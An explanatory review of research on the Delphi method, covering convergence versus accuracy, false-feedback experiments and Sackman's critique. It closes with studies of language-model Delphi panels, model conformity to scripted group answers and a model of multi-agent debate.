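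Suppose the right answer is 100. Four holdouts average 110 and six swingers average 160, so the whole group averages 140. If the swingers move halfway towards the group's average while the holdouts stay put, the swingers average 150 and the group's average falls to 134. The group has become more accurate, although nobody has learned anything about the subject, because the average the swingers moved towards included the holdouts' better-informed answers.

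This process can't take the group's average past the holdouts' 110. In the experiments, however, the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before revision and 125 after. Movement towards the middle can't explain that increase, so Dalkey looked for a second influence.

### A strong pull and a weak one

Dalkey compared how much students changed their answers with how far those answers had been from the median and from the truth. Distance from the median had by far the larger effect, but among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. Dalkey described these effects as a strong "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the true answer.

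The students couldn't see the true answer, so the second force needs an explanation. Dalkey suggested that the group had information it hadn't used in its first answers, and that feedback somehow led it to use that information. For example, a student who guessed 5,000 telephones for all of Africa might see a much higher median, remember how many large cities the continent has, and work out a better figure instead of copying the median.

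Later results cast some doubt on this explanation. In May 1969, Dalkey and Brown had 151 students make short-range forecasts, such as how many games the St. Louis Cardinals would lose that season or how long the first American astronaut would spend on the moon's surface. The students worked in eight groups of about 20, and each group made half of the 40 forecasts. Answers later became available for 32 of the 40. The groups' medians improved in 45 cases, got worse in 14 and stayed the same in 69. Dalkey and Brown then compared these changes with those on almanac questions, separating cases where the first median was too low from cases where it was too high.

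| First median | Almanac: better | Almanac: worse | Forecasts: better | Forecasts: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 78 | 32 | 31 | 10 |
| Too high | 10 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

On the almanac questions, revision helped groups whose medians started too low and hurt groups whose medians started too high. A median that starts too high and gets worse has almost certainly risen, so the medians rose in about 71% of cases when they started too low and about 74% when they started too high. The direction of revision therefore seems unrelated to whether the median started above or below the true answer. Since most medians started too low, a general tendency to revise upwards would have been enough to produce the overall gain.

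Dalkey's earlier analysis of the two forces can't rule this out, because he combined upward and downward movements to get enough cases. The forecasts are better evidence for a pull of the truth, because their medians moved in the right direction about three-quarters of the time, whether they had started too high or too low. But only 59 forecasts changed, and they were not independent tests, because several groups answered each question. Dalkey and Brown had no explanation for the difference between the two kinds of question.

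### Agreement grew more than accuracy

Agreement among people who answer independently, before any feedback, is a useful sign of accuracy. The correlation between the spread of the first answers and the error of their median was 0.39 for almanac questions and 0.63 for forecasts.

Agreement is a worse guide to accuracy after feedback, because people converge partly in response to each other's answers. On 29 of the 32 forecasting questions, the group's error grew relative to its spread, by a median factor of 1.8. For example, a panel whose error and spread both start at 20 might end with an error of 19 and a spread of 10.5. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily think the panel was much more reliable than it was. Dalkey concluded in 1969 that "too much convergence has occurred", and the later study called it "overconvergence".

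Dalkey also found that when a group's first median was already close to the truth, revision moved it further away on average. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on questions where the first answer was probably good. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a median that is exactly right can only stay the same or get worse. The advice still makes sense, and it agrees with the experiment in which finance professionals rated rewrites of the best answers below the originals. Good first answers are hard to identify, though low spread and high average confidence can help.

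### A moving average and a fixed judge

A simple model, which is not Dalkey's, shows how two such forces would affect a panel and a revision loop differently. The right answer is 100, and the panel's first estimates average 150. In every round, each panellist closes 10% of the gap between their estimate and the truth, and 40% of the gap between their estimate and the group's average. If x is one panellist's estimate and m is the average,

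new x = x + 0.1(100 − x) + 0.4(m − x)

The pull of the average lowers high estimates and raises low ones, and these changes cancel out across the panel. Only the pull of the truth changes the average, closing 10% of its gap to 100 in each round. Both pulls bring the estimates closer together, and the spread halves every round. After three rounds, the average has fallen to 136.45. Its error has shrunk by about a quarter and the spread by seven-eighths, so this panel also converges more than its accuracy justifies.

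Now suppose that a reviser starts at 150 and that a fixed judge who always favours 150 takes the place of the group's average:

new x = x + 0.1(100 − x) + 0.4(150 − x)

| Round | Panel's average | Panel's spread, % of original | Draft under the fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 145 | 50 | 145 |
| 2 | 140.5 | 25 | 142.5 |
| 3 | 136.45 | 12.5 | 141.25 |
| 10 | 117.4 | 0.1 | 140.0 |

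The first round is identical. After that, the panel's average keeps falling while the draft settles at 140, where the pull toward the truth (10% of 40) and the pull toward the judge's favourite value (40% of 10) are both 4 and cancel out. The panel doesn't settle above 100 because the value its members move toward improves as they do, whereas the judge's favourite value stays at 150 in every round.

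The draft ends at 140 wherever it starts, so one that begins at 110 gets much worse. In the panel, a member who begins with exactly the right answer moves to about 130 after three rounds, then follows the average back down. With these pulls, the draft ends up with four-fifths of a fixed judge's error, so a judge who favoured 110 would do little harm.

The model overstates how much the panel can improve, because it assumes that the pull of the truth never weakens. If it never did, students who knew almost nothing about African telephones could find the exact number by answering the question enough times. But a closed group has a limited amount of unused knowledge. If the pull of the truth halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the panel's average levels off at about 141. Under the fixed judge, the draft improves to just under 145 in two rounds, then drifts back towards 150 as the judge's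 pull becomes the only one left. The same would happen to a panel whose organisers sent back an invented median of 150 every round, as some researchers have done with other false figures.

### Thinking again

Answers might move toward the truth because of feedback, or simply because people have a second chance to think. Dalkey tested this with two groups that answered the same 20 questions again without seeing any summary, one after a day and the other after half an hour. A control group received the usual feedback.

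| Group | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, after a day | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| No feedback, after half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Control group with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Dalkey concluded that thinking again did not help and might do harm. He also wrote that both groups improved once they received feedback in a third round, but only the group that had waited half an hour did, improving on nine questions and getting worse on five. The group that had waited a day improved on six and got worse on six. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

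*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), a later experiment with a different result, compared Delphi-like procedures for forecasting economic and political events. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including one with no feedback. In Tao and colleagues' study, the crowdworkers who revised their answers without outside help also improved. So some of the gain attributed to Delphi may come from reconsidering an answer. The 1996 experiment also supported the "theory of errors", a later version of the account of holdouts and swingers, though according to its abstract, similar gains seemed to come from different processes.

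### Reasons and facts

In one of Dalkey's experiments, there was no sign that sharing panellists' reasons improved accuracy, though it ought to bring out any knowledge they have not used. Students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first answers had to explain them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. The group's medians then improved on four questions and got worse on eight. In a control group that saw only the medians and quartiles, four improved and one got worse. None of these changes was statistically significant.

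A blog summary of research on Delphi, *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), describes what appears to be the 1996 experiment. People who saw reasons without averages changed their forecasts less often than people in the other two conditions, but their accuracy improved the most because their changes were usually for the better. This is what one would expect if good arguments persuade people and bad ones don't. Dalkey's students, by contrast, saw the median alongside the reasons, so it still influenced them, and they were explaining guesses about facts they mostly didn't know.

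Dalkey had also wondered whether weaker feedback would reduce the pull of the median. Each student would learn only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider but no number to copy. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this and found it no better than the usual summary. In the same study, adding a relevant fact to the summary made the answers significantly more accurate, and more people changed their answers.

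In one series of almanac questions that Dalkey and Brown report, groups that received an additional fact cut their average error from 1.28 to 0.81, or from being off by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2. Control groups in the same series went from 1.20 to 1.14. The groups given a fact therefore improved several times as much as those that only learned what everyone else thought.

A statistical correction also seems to have done better than ordinary revision. According to *Group Judgment Technology*, a plan for a later research project led by Dalkey, people tend to underestimate uncertain numbers. Using the 63rd percentile of a group's answers instead of the median reduced the error by about 30% on average. If the researchers chose that percentile using the same answers, the gain on new questions might be smaller. Even so, researchers can correct a consistent bias once they have measured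 it, without asking the panel to revise.

### Rowe and Wright's review

The RAND experiments used students and were mostly small. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the wider evidence by counting which method was more accurate in each study. Delphi beat "statistical groups", which combine members' independent answers, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

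Excluding ties, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2, in either direction, would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the methods were equally good and the studies independent. This is fairly strong evidence that Delphi usually improves on simple averaging. But a count gives small and large studies the same weight and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results.

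Rowe and Wright cautioned that laboratory versions of Delphi often differed from the original idea, for example in how much the panellists knew about the subject and what kind of feedback they got. They thought that a Delphi closer to the original design might do better. That is possible, though an untested version can always seem better than the tested ones. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which introduces their review, notes that there were few validation studies and that they often left out relevant conditions. This makes it hard to tell whether the gains came from anonymity, feedback or repetition.

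Experiments outside the count had mixed results. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, existing work groups made real sales forecasts using four methods, including Delphi. All four were more accurate than an average of the members' first forecasts, which were biased, and the first round of Delphi produced one of the largest gains. But Graefe, in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. The 227 participants answered ten factual questions by estimating percentages. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. The task did not depend on people knowing different things, so a method designed to pool private knowledge had little chance to help.

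### Discussion followed by private estimates

Some newer procedures combine Delphi's private estimates with open discussion. Dalkey would have doubted the value of the discussion, because in the RAND experiments discussion made group estimates worse more often than better. In one comparison, anonymous feedback was more accurate than face-to-face discussion on 13 questions and less accurate on 7. But those discussion groups were trying to agree on an answer, which the newer procedures don't require.

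In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), people first study a question alone and give a best estimate with lower and upper bounds. They then see each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards, each person privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used the protocol in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* to forecast whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged 25 findings. The studies had already been repeated, but the participants were not supposed to know the results. They had about 15 minutes to study each finding and another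 15 to discuss it.

Twenty of the 25 people were more accurate after discussion, averaged over all the findings. Of the 625 individual forecasts, 254 moved towards the correct outcome, 121 moved away from it and 250 stayed the same. So about two-thirds of the changes were improvements, similar to the share for the medians in Dalkey's almanac experiments. Forecasts that improved moved by an average of 13 percentage points, and those that got worse by 11.

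Some of the gain may not have come from the discussion. Every group discussed every finding, so there was no control group that just spent another 15 minutes thinking. A few participants may also have recognised a finding and remembered how the repeat study had turned out. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten findings that had received media attention and asked people who were confident they knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, which should have limited this problem.

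A subtler difficulty comes from measuring individuals instead of groups. Wintle and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the finding held up and 0 if it didn't. For a group's forecasts of one finding,

average individual score = (average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

Lower scores are better, and people can lower their average score just by moving their forecasts closer together. Suppose three people give a finding 40%, 60% and 80% chances of holding up, and it does. Their average score is 0.187. If they all move to 60%, it falls to 0.16, although the group's average forecast hasn't changed. In the study, scores fell by 0.03 on average. That is a real benefit to the individuals, but some of it could have come just from their forecasts moving toward the group's average.

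Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, call a revision "virtuous" if it makes a person's opinion better, and distinguish this from whether the person changes their mind. In their forecasting experiment, people changed their minds least often in medium-sized groups, but group size did not affect how much their forecasts improved. So a procedure that gets more people to revise won't necessarily make them more accurate.

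A group's composition may matter more than its size. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reviewed the research and concluded that people are most likely to change their minds appropriately in groups with varied members and some protection for minority opinions. These conditions make it more likely that someone has useful information and that the others will hear it. A panel of copies of one language model would have trouble meeting the condition of varied membership.

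## Delphi experiments in which revision produced only agreement

When panellists move towards the group's median, they may be learning from it or just following it. These are hard to tell apart when the median is real, because it reflects what the other panellists know. Some researchers have therefore given panels false reports of the group's answers. An invented figure contains no information about the question, so a panel that moves towards it can get closer to the truth only by luck.

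### False feedback

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites three experiments that gave Delphi panels false figures, one by Cyphert and Gant, one by Francis, and one by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer. In all three, the panel's average answer moved toward the false figures.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer asked a class of 21 transport planners to rate the importance of nine goals for an imaginary new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they altered the summary of the ratings for one goal, keeping costs down, to make it seem much less important to the class than it was. In the second round, the ratings of that goal shifted by the equivalent of eight people, while no goal with an unaltered summary shifted by more than the equivalent of six.

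The next summary was accurate, and most of the ratings then moved back. The average ended at 5.86, slightly below its starting value of 6.14. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer suggest that people returned to their first ratings because these no longer looked far from the group's view. If so, the recovery was partly conformity too. The experiment altered the summary for only one goal and had no control group, so some of the movement may also have been ordinary wavering.

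In a better-controlled 1977 experiment, two groups of 30 US Air Force officers judged the same 30 factual statements. One group received false statistics for 15 statements and the other group for the remaining 15, so the researcher could compare answers to the same statement with and without the deception. The false statistics were highly effective at producing the answers the researcher wanted, and more rounds strengthened the effect. A similar experiment on values instead of facts had the same result.

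Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. Although they knew more than enough to give reasonable answers by themselves, most also moved towards an invented group response, and repetition again strengthened the effect.

The transport planners recovered and these two panels did not, probably because the planners received false feedback only once. A fixed judge with a quirk is more like the repeated deception, since no accurate feedback follows to correct it. The parallel isn't exact, because a judge's score, unlike an invented median, usually contains some information about quality.

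It was reasonable for panellists to follow the false figures, because someone who believes that 20 colleagues disagree has a good reason to think again. These experiments therefore show that panels could not tell a false summary from a true one, but they don't show that the panellists gave in to social pressure.

The officers' experiment suggests a way to measure how well panels can tell a real median from a false one. Suppose people shown the real median close 40% of the gap between it and their own answer. If they also close 40% of the gap when shown a false median, they are moving toward the number regardless of its merits. If they close only 10%, their own knowledge is helping them resist it.

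Confidence would be a poor warning sign. It fell among the deceived officers, but mostly rose among Tolon's panellists.

Some people may also agree without being persuaded. In the transport class, the people whose third-round ratings were closest to the most common ratings were less satisfied with the process and said they learned less from the feedback. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer worried that anonymity had made it easy to give in "only on paper", and that people might later return to their original views.

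Another experiment published in the same 1975 book found that people changed their answers even on questions where nobody else could know better. It compared the most and least dogmatic of 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. One set of questions was about what American values ought to be. Among students whose first answer lay outside the middle half of the group's answers, 59 to 72% changed it in the second round. The more dogmatic students changed their answers more often, perhaps because they treated the group's median as an authority.

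### Sackman's critique

The best-known attack on Delphi came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) drew on about 150 studies to argue that Delphi manufactures agreement. Panellists know that the organisers will report the final median as the group's best estimate, so once they have seen the median, they have in effect seen the "correct" answer. Those who still disagree also know that holding out may mean another tedious round of the same questions.

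Sackman compared this to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who watched it alone gave very different estimates of how far it moved. When they watched in groups of two or three and heard each other's estimates, their estimates converged within three sessions. Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds. But the light never moved, so Sherif's groups had nothing to learn from each other.

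Sackman also used a 1938 study in which Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. One group answered first without any information and again after receiving past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five. Another group received the correct figures.

| Past membership figures | People | Middle half of the predictions | Predictions between 30,000 and 40,000 |
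|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Correct | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 83% |
| Five times too large | The same 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 | 0.8% |

The group given false figures agreed slightly more closely, relative to the size of the numbers, than the group given correct ones. Anyone who looked only at the agreement would have trusted both groups equally. However, McGregor presented the figures as facts rather than as other people's opinions, so the study shows the effect of bad information better than the effect of a panel.

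Real panels have converged on wrong answers too. Sackman cites a Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election in which seven panellists agreed after four rounds that Adlai Stevenson would win, but Dwight Eisenhower won. One wrong forecast is weak evidence against a method, but it shows that a panel can converge over four rounds on a confident mistake.

Sackman's other main complaint was that nobody could check most Delphi forecasts. For example, experts might be asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. The term could mean printed books, the telephone, television or home computers, so the right answer could be anywhere from the sixteenth century to the twenty-first. Some organisers later asked experts whether the forecasts had come true, but Sackman objected that this only tested one set of opinions against another. Rescoring a draft with the same judge has a similar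 problem, because it only compares the judge's opinions with each other.

Panellists may also have given these questions little thought. Sackman answered all 207 questions in a Delphi study in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in his answers.

Sackman's report recommended that governments and companies stop using Delphi until experiments had established its worth. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, but he accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research. A journal devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. According to OBrien, another commentator, Brian Twiss, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that publication by RAND had given them some credibility.

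Sackman's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his recommendation. The comparison with Sherif's light fits questions about which the panel knows nothing, but not Dalkey's almanac questions, where the median usually improved when it changed. Sackman doubted that Delphi should be used for such questions, but they are among the few on which anyone can measure accuracy.

Sackman was also less strict with evidence against Delphi. He fairly objected that the face-to-face groups in a study favouring Delphi had no leaders and had to follow a rigid timetable. But he described a study of software estimates as showing substantially better results from face-to-face groups, although OBrien reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

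O'Brien's review concluded that Delphi was still unproven after 25 years. One of the studies it covers found that rounds after the first narrowed the spread of answers but added little other useful information. That study and another found that answers converged less as the time between rounds grew, which would make sense if some of the agreement was a passing response to the latest summary. Rowe and Wright's review, 21 years later, had more experiments to draw on and was more favourable.

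### Seeing other people's estimates

Later experiments on the "wisdom of crowds" tested the same process without calling it Delphi. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate geographical facts and crime statistics five times each. Some students saw no one else's answers, while the rest saw either the average or the full list. Students who saw this information gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but their groups' collective estimates did not become more accurate.

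In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that revision could make a group's average estimate more accurate. In some of their online groups, each person saw the average estimate of a few others, and everyone had the same number of contacts. The average in these groups became more accurate as the estimates converged, because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less. In other groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. The group's average moved towards that estimate, so it improved only when the estimate lay in the direction of the correct answer.

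A little algebra helps to reconcile the two experiments. Suppose the organisers send every panellist a figure f, and panellist i, whose first estimate is x_i, closes a share w_i of the gap between that estimate and f. The group's average then changes by

w̄(f − m) − Cov(w, x)

where m is the average first estimate and w̄ is the average share. Cov(w, x) is the covariance between how far people are willing to move and what they first estimated, which is positive when people with high estimates move more readily.

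If the feedback f is the actual average m, the first term is zero. The average then changes only if people with high estimates revise more or less readily than people with low ones. If the feedback is false, the first term moves the average towards the false figure.

In the following example, the right answer is 100, and three people start with estimates of 100, 150 and 200. Anyone who revises their estimate moves it halfway to the figure sent back.

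| Figure sent back | Who moves | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, the honest average | Everyone | 125, 150, 175 | 150 |
| 150, the honest average | Everyone but the most accurate person | 100, 150, 175 | 141.7 |
| 150, the honest average | Everyone but the least accurate person | 125, 150, 200 | 158.3 |
| 200, a false average | Everyone | 150, 175, 200 | 175 |

The estimates become more alike in every row, but the average improves only in the second. The last row also describes a group in which everyone sees only the answer of the person who said 200, so a badly informed central person does as much damage as a deception. A judge that scores every draft is similarly central to a revision loop.

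Becker, Brackbill and Centola's groups in which everyone had the same number of contacts resembled the second row, and Lorenz's groups were closer to the first. Network structure can't explain this difference, because Lorenz's groups had no central person either. Perhaps their best-informed members did not stick to their estimates, or the effect was too small to detect in groups of 12 answering six questions.

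The choice of measure also matters, as it did with the replication forecasts. In the first row of the table, the individuals' average squared error falls from about 4,167 to 2,917, even though the group's average stays at 150.

### Panels with no right answer

Many Delphi panels now decide what should matter instead of estimating a fact. In medicine, for example, they help choose a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every trial of a treatment should report. Researchers have no correct list to compare the panel's list with, so they can measure the panel's agreement but not its accuracy.

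In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested whether the content of feedback changes what such panels choose. Patients and health professionals rated possible items from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's earlier ratings or those of both groups, shown separately. An item stayed on a group's list if at least 70% of the group rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower.

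The table shows how often patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep an item.

| Subject | People in round two | Saw own group's ratings | Saw both groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 164 | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 252 | 65% | 78% |

Agreement was higher in all three trials when people saw both patients' and professionals' ratings. The oesophageal figures are the least certain because people who saw only their own group's ratings had received shorter questionnaires, so the comparison covers 29 items for them and 51 for the others. But on the 29 items that everyone rated, patients' and professionals' average ratings were still closer together when they had seen both sets (0.23 points apart instead of 0.40).

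The kind of feedback influenced the direction in which people changed their ratings, but it had almost no effect on how many they changed or how far. Most groups changed about half of their ratings with either kind, so a count of revisions would not have shown the feedback's influence.

Whose ratings people saw also affected which items they kept. In the colorectal trial, patients initially rated passing blood 7 on average, while professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who saw only patients' ratings considered it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. As a result, only the first group kept the item.

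Patients seem to have deferred to professionals on that item, but not on another. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did (8 against 7), yet patients who saw this were less likely to call it essential than patients who didn't (56% against 74%). With only 42 and 44 patients in the two groups, chance could explain some of these gaps. Across the three trials, Brookes and colleagues tested 240 differences in second-round ratings and found 21 significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 12. The pattern in overall agreement is more convincing than any single item's result.

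An earlier trial by Stephen Campbell and colleagues (1999) had a similar result. They randomly assigned doctors and healthcare managers to see either their own group's ratings or those of the whole panel, and the participants chose different quality indicators depending on which ratings they saw.

Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's ratings separately. This makes sense if the aim is a list that both patients and surgeons can accept, and it shows disagreements that a single average would hide. But higher agreement doesn't make the list better. Patients may have learned from professionals why an outcome matters, or they may have given up something important to them because professionals rated it lower. An independent measure would be to ask new patients, who had seen nobody's ratings, to compare the two lists.

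Agreement can also rise because panellists drop out. Suppose eight panellists rate an item 8 and two rate it 3. If those two leave, the average rises from 7 to 8 and the panel becomes unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind. Brookes and colleagues lost 10 to 22% of their panellists between rounds, and they cite a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl as evidence that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out. OBrien mentions another panel that lost about 80% of its members.

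### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

In the RAND experiments, agreement among panellists was a better guide to accuracy before feedback than after it. Organisers who publish only the final range leave out the initial range, which is the better guide. They may also press panellists who still disagree to reach agreement.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed ending a Delphi when the distribution of answers stops changing instead of when people agree, so a panel can finish split between two views. They counted a distribution as stable once it changed by less than 15% between rounds, because about that share of people changed their rating even when they had already given the most common one. Answers that are stable by this rule can still be wrong.

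After the first round, accuracy depends largely on whether the better-informed panellists keep their answers. Encouragingly, Rowe, Wright and McColl's study linked greater expertise to smaller changes of opinion. But Tolon's mathematically trained panellists followed a false median. Asking everyone to be more stubborn would not help, because badly informed panellists would cut back their revisions as much as the others.

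Organisers can instead improve the feedback by giving people reasons or facts, not just a number. In a 2016 experiment, Jurian Meijering and Hilde Tobi showed some panellists only the reasons behind the group's answers and others the reasons with summary statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but those who saw only reasons agreed less in the end. The statistics therefore seem to have increased agreement without making people more willing to change their minds. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Dalkey and colleagues could measure accuracy on almanac questions, and they improved it by adding a relevant fact to the usual summary.

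Panellists also depend on the summary being accurate, and they usually can't check it. Organisers can test the process by including a few questions whose answers they know but the panel doesn't. If panellists' answers to those questions converge over the rounds without getting closer to the right answers, their agreement on the other questions deserves little trust.

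## Language models as Delphi panellists

Researchers can run a Delphi study with a panel of language models in minutes and start afresh each time. With human experts, a study takes months and can't be repeated under the same conditions, because taking part changes what the experts think. Researchers can also fill a panel with copies of one model, which helps to separate the effects of averaging, feedback and variety among panellists.

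### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model. The five panellists run on the same model but have different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each reads the same briefing and gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A mediator summarises the estimates and arguments without naming anyone, and the panellists revise. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median of their estimates.

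To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests. They hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other rates and descriptions of the agents. Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points. On two of the tests, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero when the panel did not know which agents and test the numbers came from, so the panels relied on knowledge of the agents.

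The panels in this test answered only once, so it didn't measure the effect of revision. It also didn't measure how much averaging helped, because Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with simple rules instead of with a single panellist.

The panels did revise their answers when Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, but the questions in those studies have no known correct answers. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8, on the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. Agreement was worse on open-ended quantities. When asked how many criminal groups would be active if attackers had highly capable AI, the human panel gave a final median of 30, GPT-5.1's panel 27 and Claude's 175. Both models' medians for the ice sheets' contribution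 to sea level by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human figure of 120 mm.

The second round mainly produced agreement within each panel. In a study of ransomware, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better indicators of uncertainty than the final spread, which is similar to what Dalkey found with students.

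In one case, revision removed the intended answer from Claude's panel. The briefing for a question about ransom payments listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the average among victims who pay, but its wording also allowed an average over all victims, which is $165,000. The human experts took the first reading, while four of the five panellists in each model panel took the second. The exception in Claude's panel began at $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, this panellist called itself an outlier and moved to $275,000, which fits neither reading. The exception in GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and said that the others were probably answering a different question.

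Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question. In the scenario with the least capable AI, every panellist's first estimate was now within 6% of $550,000.

### A panel that nobody can score

*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as both organiser and panellists in twelve studies of how generative AI would develop. Each study had five rounds and 5 or 15 panellists, who differed only in their assigned nationality, education and experience. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all twelve studies, and economic inequality in eleven.

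These panels can't be scored for accuracy, because many of the results are proposals, such as "AI embassies" to mediate disputes, and the predictions rarely specify a date or a measurable outcome. The themes recur, so the procedure is fairly repeatable, but one model given the same opening questions would tend to repeat itself whether or not it was right. Bertolotti and Mari acknowledge that the themes may come from the questions or from the model's biases. The model's knowledge also ended more than a year before the study, a long time in this field.

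They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the panellists had no strong personalities to sway one another. Experiments on conformity suggest that models follow a group anyway.

### Following the group

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered after six other participants, whose answers the researchers had scripted. The conformity rate is the share of the questions a model got right alone that it then got wrong in the group.

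In the "Trust" condition, the other participants gave right answers in earlier rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer in the last one. Llama3-70B's conformity rate was 14.7% when the group gave wrong answers with no earlier rounds, 33.9% with one earlier round and 44.4% with five, so the first round raised it more than the next four combined. These rounds gave the group a record of being right, whereas a Delphi panel returns to the same question each time. Some trust in a group with a good record is also reasonable.

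The measure doesn't always capture conformity, either. In the Doubt condition, the group was wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. Llama3-70B then got wrong 69.9% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, apparently because it had learned to discount the group's answers. In the Trust condition, asking a model to check its answer cut Llama3-70B's rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

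Current models still conform to a group, depending on what the group proposes. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. It adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer.

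Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times each. In one, a surgeon "remained ___" throughout a long operation despite the chaos in the emergency room. The model then chose among the word it had used most often, an alternative and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the choices of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. The participants all picked whichever of the first two words the model had chosen less often alone. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word when ten participants had picked it than when choosing alone.

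| Alternative to the model's most frequent word | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A word the model had often used itself | 49 |
| A word it had never used, close in meaning | 30 |
| A word it had never used, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| A word it had never used, very different in meaning | 0 |

A single participant produced an increase of 22 points for words the model had used itself. The effect grew with the number of participants up to five, then levelled off. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

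Ten sentences are a narrow test. Most of the blanks have several good answers, so a writer might sensibly accept a colleague's preference for "calm" over "composed". But the models were most willing to follow when the difference was small and plausible, as it often is between successive estimates or drafts. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of such steps could lead a model far from its first answer, though they did not test this.

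### Why debate may not raise accuracy

Following a group does no harm if the group is right. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) calculated what happens on average when identical models debate by reading each other's answers and then answering again. They assume that each model has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. All the models start with the same weights and see every answer, including their own. Each time a model sees an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight, whether the answer is right or wrong.

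Let S be the total weight and p the share on the right answer, so that p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The right answer then has weight pS. If N models answer, the expected number of right answers is Np. After the models read them, the expected share on the right answer is

(pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

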